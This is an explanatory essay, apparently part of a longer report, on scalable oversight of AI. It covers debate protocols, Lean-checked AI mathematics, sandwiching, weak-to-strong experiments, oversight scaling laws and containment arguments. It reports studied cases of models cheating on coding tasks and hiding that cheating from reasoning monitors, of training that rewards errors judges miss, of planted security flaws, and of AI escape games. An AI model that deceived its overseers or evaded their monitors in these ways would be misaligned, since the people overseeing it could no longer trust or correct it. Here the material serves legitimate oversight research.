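Real debaters have limited computing power, and this lets a liar win even when her opponent knows that she is lying. For example, Alice might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A fast test shows Bob that the number has factors without revealing them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten statements is false but cannot tell which. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true one, and he has to guess again whenever she subdivides a range. The judge could run the fast test here, but most questions have no such test. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it came up in experiments, and researchers call such arguments obfuscated.

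The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the simplest version, Bob works through the same steps and points to one he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a rater might need to read only a few sentences of an enormous contract. The method works only if careful people could judge the complete argument given enough time. For a large computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every part works.

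*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to work without the complete argument. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks an estimate, says whether it is too high or too low, and gets a reward that depends on how wrong it is. In the example of the large number, Bob can say that each range has a one-in-ten chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't pick out a bad estimate, and she gets almost no reward. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more.

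Bob could defeat honest arguments too by giving low probabilities to many true subclaims. The theory therefore protects only arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives a ρ of 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, since a 1 per cent chance of error at each step could add up to certain failure.

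The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which protects the judge from lies but makes the method less useful. The honest side's guaranteed reward also shrinks with depth, to only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for an argument with *d* levels of subclaims. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, and the computing power Bob needs grows with the square of the denominator. The theory is therefore most promising for shallow arguments with plenty of independent evidence.

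An early version of this paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and corrected. Experts can miss mistakes in their own proofs, which is one reason to have software check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean, the language Epoch AI required for the Erdős problems, to check one of the main theorems in their 2023 paper.

### Machine-written mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. An unreleased model produced most of their content. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Few people could have produced any of these results, so the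 release is a good test of whether people can check work they could not have done themselves.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. The kernel needs no mathematical talent to do this, and it applies the same checks however skilled or dishonest the author is. Lean lets an author leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, so readers should look for that word. Quartz (2026) reports that "sorry" did not appear in the Lean proofs of the ten results OpenAI had announced in August. Readers should also check that the author has not added an axiom that assumes what the proof is meant to show. If there are no gaps or extra axioms and the kernel works correctly, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

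Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow, but models can now do much of this work. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that putting it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

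### What the formal statement says

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. A small mistake in a definition can completely change a theorem. For example, in Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are whole numbers from zero upwards. An author may also add a condition that nothing can satisfy. A theorem about all fluids that meet an impossible condition is true, because no such fluid exists to contradict it, but it is worthless. People therefore still have to read the final statement and every definition it relies on, but these are usually far shorter than the proof, so reading them takes much less work than checking the proof by hand.

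A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the formal proof does not show that the written proof is correct, and people would read the written proof to learn how the solution works.

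On 26 October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, in the sense that this part of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It described the result as part of another famous prize problem. A committee of physicists held back the 1,147-page proof at first and later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the result is a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem excludes this kind unless the solver also proves further properties. The blogger is a harsh critic of OpenAI, but the claim about the prize would be misleading even if every line of the code were correct. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the Lean statements agree with the claims in prose. This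 is the right thing for people to check, but they have to check the claims in the press release too.

### The results without formal proofs

Only about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean proofs, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. The rest depend on human readers to check them. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in February, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review." In August the company formalised all ten of its new results and took responsibility for their correctness, but by October it was producing results faster than it formalised them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying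 that about half of the results were published without full verification.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same work. The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the wrong sign, while Infobae credits outside experts.

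The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up 2.4 per cent of the release. Because that figure counts only errors found within a day or so, it is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, and nobody yet knows how many of those are wrong.

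Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The model's verdict is weak evidence against the result, because a judge that cannot follow an argument may reject a correct one. A weaker judge can also accept a wrong argument, which is more dangerous.

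### Where checking is as hard as producing

Checking work is unusually easy in mathematics, but even there it depends on the producer's help. Anyone can multiply two secret 300-digit primes and announce that the result has exactly two prime factors. The claim is easy to check if the producer reveals the primes. Otherwise, nobody knows a practical way to check it, so judging the work is much harder than producing it.

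Code often has a similar problem because its specification, the description of what it should do, is incomplete. Suppose a customer wants a program to sort a list of names, but specifies only that the names must come out in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets the specification, since an empty list is never out of order. The customer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. This gap is easy to see for a sorting program, but for a hospital's record system, noticing what nobody thought to specify may be the hardest part of checking. Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same difficulty about mathematical guarantees of safety in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where the formal definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude some catastrophes.

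Testing checks a program only on the inputs people try. A program that takes a 20-digit number has 10²⁰ possible inputs, so a million tests cover one in a hundred trillion of them. They will almost certainly miss a fault that appears on a single input. A proof can cover every input, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it behaves correctly.

Long-term consequences are even harder to check, because the only direct way is to wait. Debate can help somewhat, since two systems can argue about a forecast step by step, but a dishonest system can exploit chance. Suppose an outcome depends on 20 independent events, each with a 50% chance of happening. One system can describe a future in which all 20 go the way it wants. The judge has no reason to object to any single step, yet the whole sequence has about a one-in-a-million chance. Irving and colleagues found no natural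 protocol for such cases. The 2023 theory allows for judgements that vary at random, but this would help with a forecast only if somebody could estimate the odds of each step, and reliable odds may not exist for a new technology.

Strategy is also hard to check because opponents respond to what one does. In Go, two strong programs can test a move by playing out the rest of the game, because the rules are known and the game ends. A government cannot replay a negotiation with the other side's best replies. Similarly, people often learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing only after somebody has pursued it. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own questions, because they seemed too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of. If so, the choice of questions may have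 had less scrutiny than the answers.

The argument against oversight therefore applies only to work that comes without evidence a weaker judge can use, but that includes much of what people would want from a very capable system. Partial checks are possible even for this work. An overseer who cannot tell whether a strategy is the best one may still see that it is illegal or relies on a false claim.

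### Honest mistakes and selected ones

A check also needs to be better when the producer is adversarial, because an adversarial producer selects errors that the judge will miss, while an honest one makes mistakes for reasons unrelated to the judge.

Suppose a judge catches 95 per cent of flawed work. If an honest producer's work is flawed 10 per cent of the time, the judge will let through a flawed piece about once in 200. Now suppose an adversarial producer can think of 100 different flawed versions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the judge. The chance that at least one would get through is

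1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If the producer knows the judge well enough to predict which flawed version of its work the judge will accept, it can submit that version and almost always succeed. The judge's average accuracy has not changed, but it is no longer a good measure of the risk. In a small test of debate by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, where the judge was easiest to fool.

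A producer can be adversarial in this sense without intending to deceive anyone. Training on ratings makes approved answers more probable, including wrong answers the raters failed to catch. A model whose mistakes were random at first may end up making mostly the kinds its raters overlook. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one an AI judge scores highest also selects for mistakes the judge misses. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that AI judges agree well with people on the whole but tend to favour answers for their length or their position in a list. Selection can favour answers that benefit from these biases even if the model has no representation of the judge.

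When a producer may be trying to fool the judge, the judge needs a guarantee that holds for every possible strategy, rather than accuracy averaged over typical work. The Lean kernel comes close to providing one for the step from axioms to theorem, because an author's cleverness doesn't help get an invalid proof accepted. Debate is meant to provide one by having an opponent look for flaws chosen to escape the judge's notice.

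Zhang and colleagues work out what such a guarantee requires when the checker is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. They assume a known limit on how often each check passes a false claim, whatever the producer does. Randomizing the check can provide that limit. For instance, to test a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, one can multiply the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones, multiply the same column by the second table and then the first, and compare the two results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, and the test takes far less work than repeating the full multiplication. The producer must commit to its answer before the column is drawn, or it could choose an error that the test would miss.

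More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose each check passes a false claim at most 52 per cent of the time, allowing for human error, and the human judge wrongly fails a true claim 2 per cent of the time. A false claim then passes all five of five checks at most about 4 per cent of the time, and a true one about 90 per cent. With 20 checks, a false claim passes them all at most about two times in a million, but a true one passes only 67 per cent of the time. Tired reviewers would make more errors of both kinds.

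Most work that people want to oversee has no test with a known limit of this kind. Nobody can say how often a reviewer would miss a false claim about a company's strategy if the producer had chosen the claim to survive the reviewer's questions. An overseer can instead refuse work that comes without checkable evidence, as prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments. This rule would exclude some correct and valuable answers, and a company may find it hard to keep if its competitors accept work without such evidence.

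## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system

To measure how often an overseer misses false claims, researchers need someone who knows which claims are false. This makes it hard to study oversight of a system that outperforms everyone at a task, because nobody can check the overseer's verdicts. If some experts still outperform the system, they could oversee it themselves, so the method being tested is unnecessary. Researchers therefore use substitute experiments in which the overseer is weaker than the system, but an expert or an answer key can still determine who was right.

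### Non-experts with experts as referees

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) develop a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed, called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

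Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with much outdated and mistaken writing. People with no medical training would have to find a way to get only sound advice from it, and doctors would then check the results. If the doctors approved the advice, the method would have worked for people who could not tell good advice from bad. Researchers hope to find methods reliable enough to use later on tasks where no one can check the answers.

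Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts. One task used specialised exam questions. The other used questions about short stories of about 5,000 words and gave participants five minutes, which is too little time to read the story. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and ask it questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

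| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to test the model's answers by asking about each possible answer in a new conversation, or by asking for a quotation and looking it up in the story. But they also accepted some false claims that sounded plausible. On the exam questions where the combined vote gave an answer 99 per cent confidence, that answer was right only 81 per cent of the time.

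The experiment was small, with four people per task. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each group for outscoring the model unaided, since that person was not a weaker overseer. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone overseeing a system that outperforms all experts would not get this feedback.

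### Small models supervising large ones

Another substitute replaces the human overseer with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a large model on those flawed labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. Their measure of success is

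performance gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small supervisor scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 78, and the copy trained on correct answers scores 90. The performance gap recovered is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6. A value of 0 would mean that the large model did no better than its supervisor. The results of 23 and 97 per cent in Anthropic's contest between researchers and Claude agents were also values of the performance gap recovered.

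As with a model that imitates human text, training rewards the student for copying its teacher, mistakes included, so with unlimited data the student should end up no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues argue that it can still do better because a large model has already learned most of what the task requires from its original training text. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which task people want done, which even flawed labels can do.

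"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a 2023 OpenAI paper, tested whether a strong model can outperform the weaker model whose labels it is trained on. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. It typically closed about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and the performance GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, it closed nearly 80 per cent of the gap.

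Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and a larger student recovered less of it than a smaller one under the same supervisor. Using models of intermediate size, each supervising the next, improved the results. On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the large models usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and intermediate models didn't help. This is the most worrying result for oversight, because developers who train on human ratings use a reward model to predict preferences.

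The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose early in training, then fell as it fitted the faulty labels more closely. Stopping training at the best moment would have helped, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which a real overseer of a superior system would lack. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

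*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research, which has partly explained these results and found at least one new danger. One theoretical analysis relates the student's gain to how much it ends up disagreeing with its supervisor's labels, which fits the success of training for confidence. Other researchers have improved results by repeatedly correcting the labels, or by training first on easy problems, where the supervisor is reliable, and then on hard ones. But in 2025 Wenkai Yang and colleagues described strong models that behaved well within their supervisor's knowledge and remained misaligned outside it, so an overseer who checked only familiar subjects would miss the problem.

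### Debates before a judge who cannot see the evidence

In theory, two competing systems can help a judge who could not assess either one alone. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this idea with people in every role (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). The judge had to answer hard questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Each could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software confirmed were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

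The researchers scored judges as follows, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round:

score = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

The formula rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for not letting the debate run until the debaters have quoted the whole story.

Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after questioning one adviser. The debates were also about a third shorter than the questioning sessions. Advisers who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge about 40 per cent of the time. Many of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team, so they were probably better at debating than most people.

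The judges' mistakes suggest that with more skilful speakers, debate might become more reliable and sessions with one adviser less reliable. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater might have found. In 52 per cent of the single-adviser sessions that judges got wrong, the adviser had obscured the evidence, which a more skilful adviser might do more effectively.

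Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this prediction with language models as debaters, again on stories that the judge could not read. The judge's accuracy rose when they made both debaters more persuasive and fell when they made a single adviser more persuasive. A strong model judging debates was 75.6 per cent accurate, compared with 92.5 per cent for a judge who could read the story. The debaters' quotations therefore gave the judge some of the missing information but were still a poor substitute for the full story.

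Debate does not always help. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 for the debaters and advisers, judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with one adviser. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the choice of method to matter. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. One likely reason is that a judge can understand a quotation from a story it has not read, but may not be able to follow a step in a proof even when a debater points to it.

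People also bring their own opinions to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debates with 448 single-adviser sessions on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate produced more accurate verdicts both among judges with mainstream views and among those sceptical of the scientific consensus, though the mainstream judges benefited more. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 per cent with a single adviser and 9.9 per cent with debate. Becoming surer of a mistake is a problem for any overseer who relies on their own confidence to decide when to investigate further.

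### What happens as the gap grows

These experiments each compare a few overseers with a few systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out how success changes as the gap in ability grows. They borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If the overseer has rating *G* in some game and the system it oversees has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

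1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about once in 11 games. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They had language models play four games against each other in both roles, and drew lines relating general ability to skill in each role.

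The table gives the projected chance that oversight succeeds when the system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. In this projection, the overseer can work through models of intermediate ability if that raises the chance of success.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two sides | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through group discussion | 13.5 |
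| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4 |

Debate looks best here, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. More promisingly, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the model hiding the fault more than the one looking for it. Stronger models won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better.

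Intermediate models help only under some conditions, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game when both sides are equally able, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 52 per cent. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent. The theory also assumes that a model that has passed one check is trustworthy enough to carry out the next.

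Even a small failure rate adds up if people have to repeat the process and a single failure cannot be undone. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without one is about half.

The percentages in the table come from the fitted lines rather than from counting games at a gap of exactly 400 points, and the researchers had told the models to play villains. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which is related to ability but not the same. The figures are therefore poor estimates of the risk from any real system. The general pattern is more believable. The projected chance of success mostly falls as the gap grows, at a rate that depends heavily on the task.

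### Splitting the work among specialists

A system may know more than any one specialist without knowing more than all of them combined. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, suggest asking specialists only what they can answer. A heart specialist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct, and most answers will be "no".

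These rejections are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Let *K* be the number of options, *A* the system's accuracy, and *q* the share of questions on which it avoids the option the specialist rejected. A correct answer always avoids that option. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), because it is equally likely to be any of the wrong options. Solving for *A* gives

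*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If the system avoids the rejected option on 90 per cent of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 per cent. A rejection carries less information than a correct answer. For a system that is right on 80 per cent of such questions, 350 rejections give an estimate as precise as 100 correct answers would.

On a set of medical abstracts, rejections gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8 per cent, against 70.4 per cent from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports, with 16 industries to choose from, the estimates were 10.8 and 19.4 per cent respectively, with very wide margins of error. Combining a few correct answers with many rejections gave steadier results. The researchers also used rejections in place of correct answers to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting agents beat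 several hand-made designs.

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists by generating the rejections from known answers, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. Real specialists might wrongly rule out a rare disease in their own field. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer, which people rarely have when they ask a system for a plan.

### Adjusting how cautious to be

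Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, accept that weak overseers will miss things and try to limit how often this does harm. An agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default. Each overseer scores all of them. The software adds up how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the default, and calls the total the penalty. It then picks the action with the highest value of

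usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − target), where the loss is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 if not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5 per cent, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Harmful actions therefore settle at no more than about one in 20 over the long run.

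The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, ranging from minimal to thorough, and half the time they told it to put a security flaw in the thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch after seeing only a few files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches deployed (per cent) | Problems solved (per cent) |
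|---|---|---|
| Always the thorough one | 55.0 | 29.0 |
| Target of 25 per cent | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| Target of 10 per cent | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Target of 5 per cent | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Always the minimal one | 0.0 | 12.0 |

The method hit its 5 per cent target exactly but lost about half the solved problems. The reviewers also may not have contributed much. The guarantee holds even if overseers are bad at spotting flaws, because the software then chooses the minimal patch more often. Picking the thorough patch at random one time in 11, and the minimal one otherwise, would reach the same 5 per cent without any reviewers and solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems. The ten reviewers raised this to 14.3 per cent, or roughly two more problems out of 300.

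A more basic limitation is that the software has to learn after each action whether the action did harm. The theory allows for some delay and error in this information, but a weaker overseer may never find out about a well-hidden flaw. Overman and Bayati also say that a method for controlling a long-run average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. If a single failure could be disastrous, it doesn't help much that the software becomes more careful afterwards.

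### Weak critics

Jin and colleagues require even less of the overseer. A strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model can help just by pointing out that the answer ignores a condition in the question, without knowing the correct answer or deciding whether the strong model is right.

On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve 40 per cent of them alone raised the strong model's score from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of two problems. Another pair of models improved from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent on hard science questions and from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on following detailed instructions. The researchers did not test the strong model revising its answer without a critique, so some of this improvement may come from the chance to revise.

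Bad critiques can cancel the benefit of having a critic. With 16 attempts at each science question, the strong model found the right answer at least once on 83.8 per cent of questions without a critic and 90.4 per cent with one. The figure was 83.3 per cent when the researchers chose, wherever they could, critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones.

They also trained strong models to answer as they would after a helpful critique. On 121 science questions, a small model's average score rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 per cent, then fell to 39.3 by the end of training. The peak overstates the method's benefit because it was picked by looking at the test results. The training also kept only critiques that led to a correct answer, so it required an answer key. Using one is reasonable for testing whether weak criticism can help, but it leaves out the main difficulty of overseeing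 a superior system, which is deciding which criticism to trust.

None of these three papers reports that anyone has used its method in a commercial product.

### How judges go wrong

Training a system can also make its overseers worse at judging it. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human ratings in the usual way, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about stories and 18 points for programming problems.

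This is the selection effect described earlier, in which training favours the errors a judge misses. A rise in approval is therefore weak evidence of better work unless someone checks a sample more thoroughly than the raters did. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent who points out errors can make persuasive skill less harmful, but an ordinary conversation with an AI system has no such opponent. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI system's explanations generally made people trust it too much and made the human-AI team less accurate.

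AI judges don't get tired as human judges do, but they may make the same mistakes as the models they judge. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, AI overseers may become less independent of the models they judge while people come to rely on them more.

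Adding overseers helps much less if they share blind spots. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses 20 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, about one fault in ten million gets past all ten. If they all miss the same faults, 20 per cent still get through. Ten copies of one model, like the reviewers in Overman and Bayati's experiment, are probably closer to the second case, even though seeing different files gives them some independence. A mixed panel of people and different models might do better, but its designers would have to measure how often the members fail together as well as how often each one fails.

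### Where overseers get their information

Overseers of current systems do not have to rely on finished work alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities in 2026. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the study, which identifies four places to look:

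- the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working
- its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts
- its actions in the outside world
- its messages to other AI systems

The institute concludes that current methods "largely work well for today's AI systems." Unlike the three experimental methods above, these are already in use. Developers combine several of them, including monitoring what models do, reading their reasoning, testing their behaviour and examining their activations. But the institute also lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Some pressures are already visible, such as models' growing ability to recognise tests. It warns that some losses could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that make oversight possible.

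Monitoring a model's written reasoning works now but might not keep working. A weak overseer who cannot tell whether a program contains a subtle fault may still understand a sentence in the model's reasoning that describes a plan to insert one. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model for cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this was far more effective than looking only at its actions and answers. They also rewarded the stronger model for reasoning that the monitor approved. A little of this training helped, but after too much of it the model still often cheated and its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. Developers who want to use written reasoning for oversight therefore have a reason not to train heavily on the monitor's ratings of it.

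The method also depends on models doing their important reasoning in text. Some experts expect companies to adopt designs that let a model reason entirely in its internal activations, while others disagree. If such designs became standard, overseers would lose one of their best sources of information, even if the models were no more intelligent. The experts also disagree about whether watching and blocking a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm if its reasoning became unreadable. UK AISI recommends that developers preserve their existing sources of information and invest in newer methods as a fallback, though it considers those methods too immature to make up for the expected losses.

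### Beyond the reach of a referee

In all these experiments, researchers scored the overseer only on tasks with known correct answers. Calculating performance gap recovered, for example, requires training a copy of the strong model on correct answers to find the ceiling. Without those answers, researchers can't calculate the ceiling and may be unable to tell a supervisor that recovers 60 per cent of the gap from one that recovers none.

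Burns and colleagues give two reasons why a gap between people and a superior system may also be harder to bridge than a gap between two models. The first is that GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do the test tasks well, so a small supervisor only had to bring out an ability that the text already demonstrated. Text written by people would not demonstrate knowledge that no person has, so that knowledge might be harder to bring out. The second is that a future model will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people judge things, so it may learn to predict a human rater's answers more easily than GPT-4 learned to predict a small model's mistakes. Training could then produce a system that tells people what they already believe and gets high ratings without doing any better than its supervisors.

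Most judges in the debate experiments could have settled the question themselves if they had been given the story to read. An overseer who doesn't understand a new scientific theory can't be given that understanding simply by being handed a text. Engels and colleagues' lines describe differences in ability, but only among existing models. Their theory allows skill to level off above or below certain points, so extending a straight line to a much larger gap assumes that no such point lies in between.

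Machine-checked mathematics could extend these experiments to work beyond any expert's ability. Researchers could have people or weaker models judge a mixture of true and false mathematical claims from a system that outperforms every mathematician, then use the proof checker Lean to find out which judgments were right. The overseers would not see the Lean results until the end. This method would only work for claims that software can settle, so an overseer who did well might still do badly on a business strategy or a research plan, where people would need the oversight most.

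## Whether control requires equal intelligence

Researchers who test weaker overseers assume that some method of oversight might work. Several writers have argued that none can, because a less intelligent party can never control a more intelligent one. Their arguments draw on the theory of computation, cybernetics and the difficulty of predicting the moves of a better player.

### The halting problem

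In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a tester existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

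Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to AI. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their final version in 2021. They imagine a monitor that has to block a program whenever it would harm people and let it run whenever it would not. They argue as follows:

1. The monitor needs a test that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
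2. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops.
4. The test for harm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops, and no test can do that for every program.
5. A superintelligent machine could run any program at all, so no monitor can contain it perfectly.

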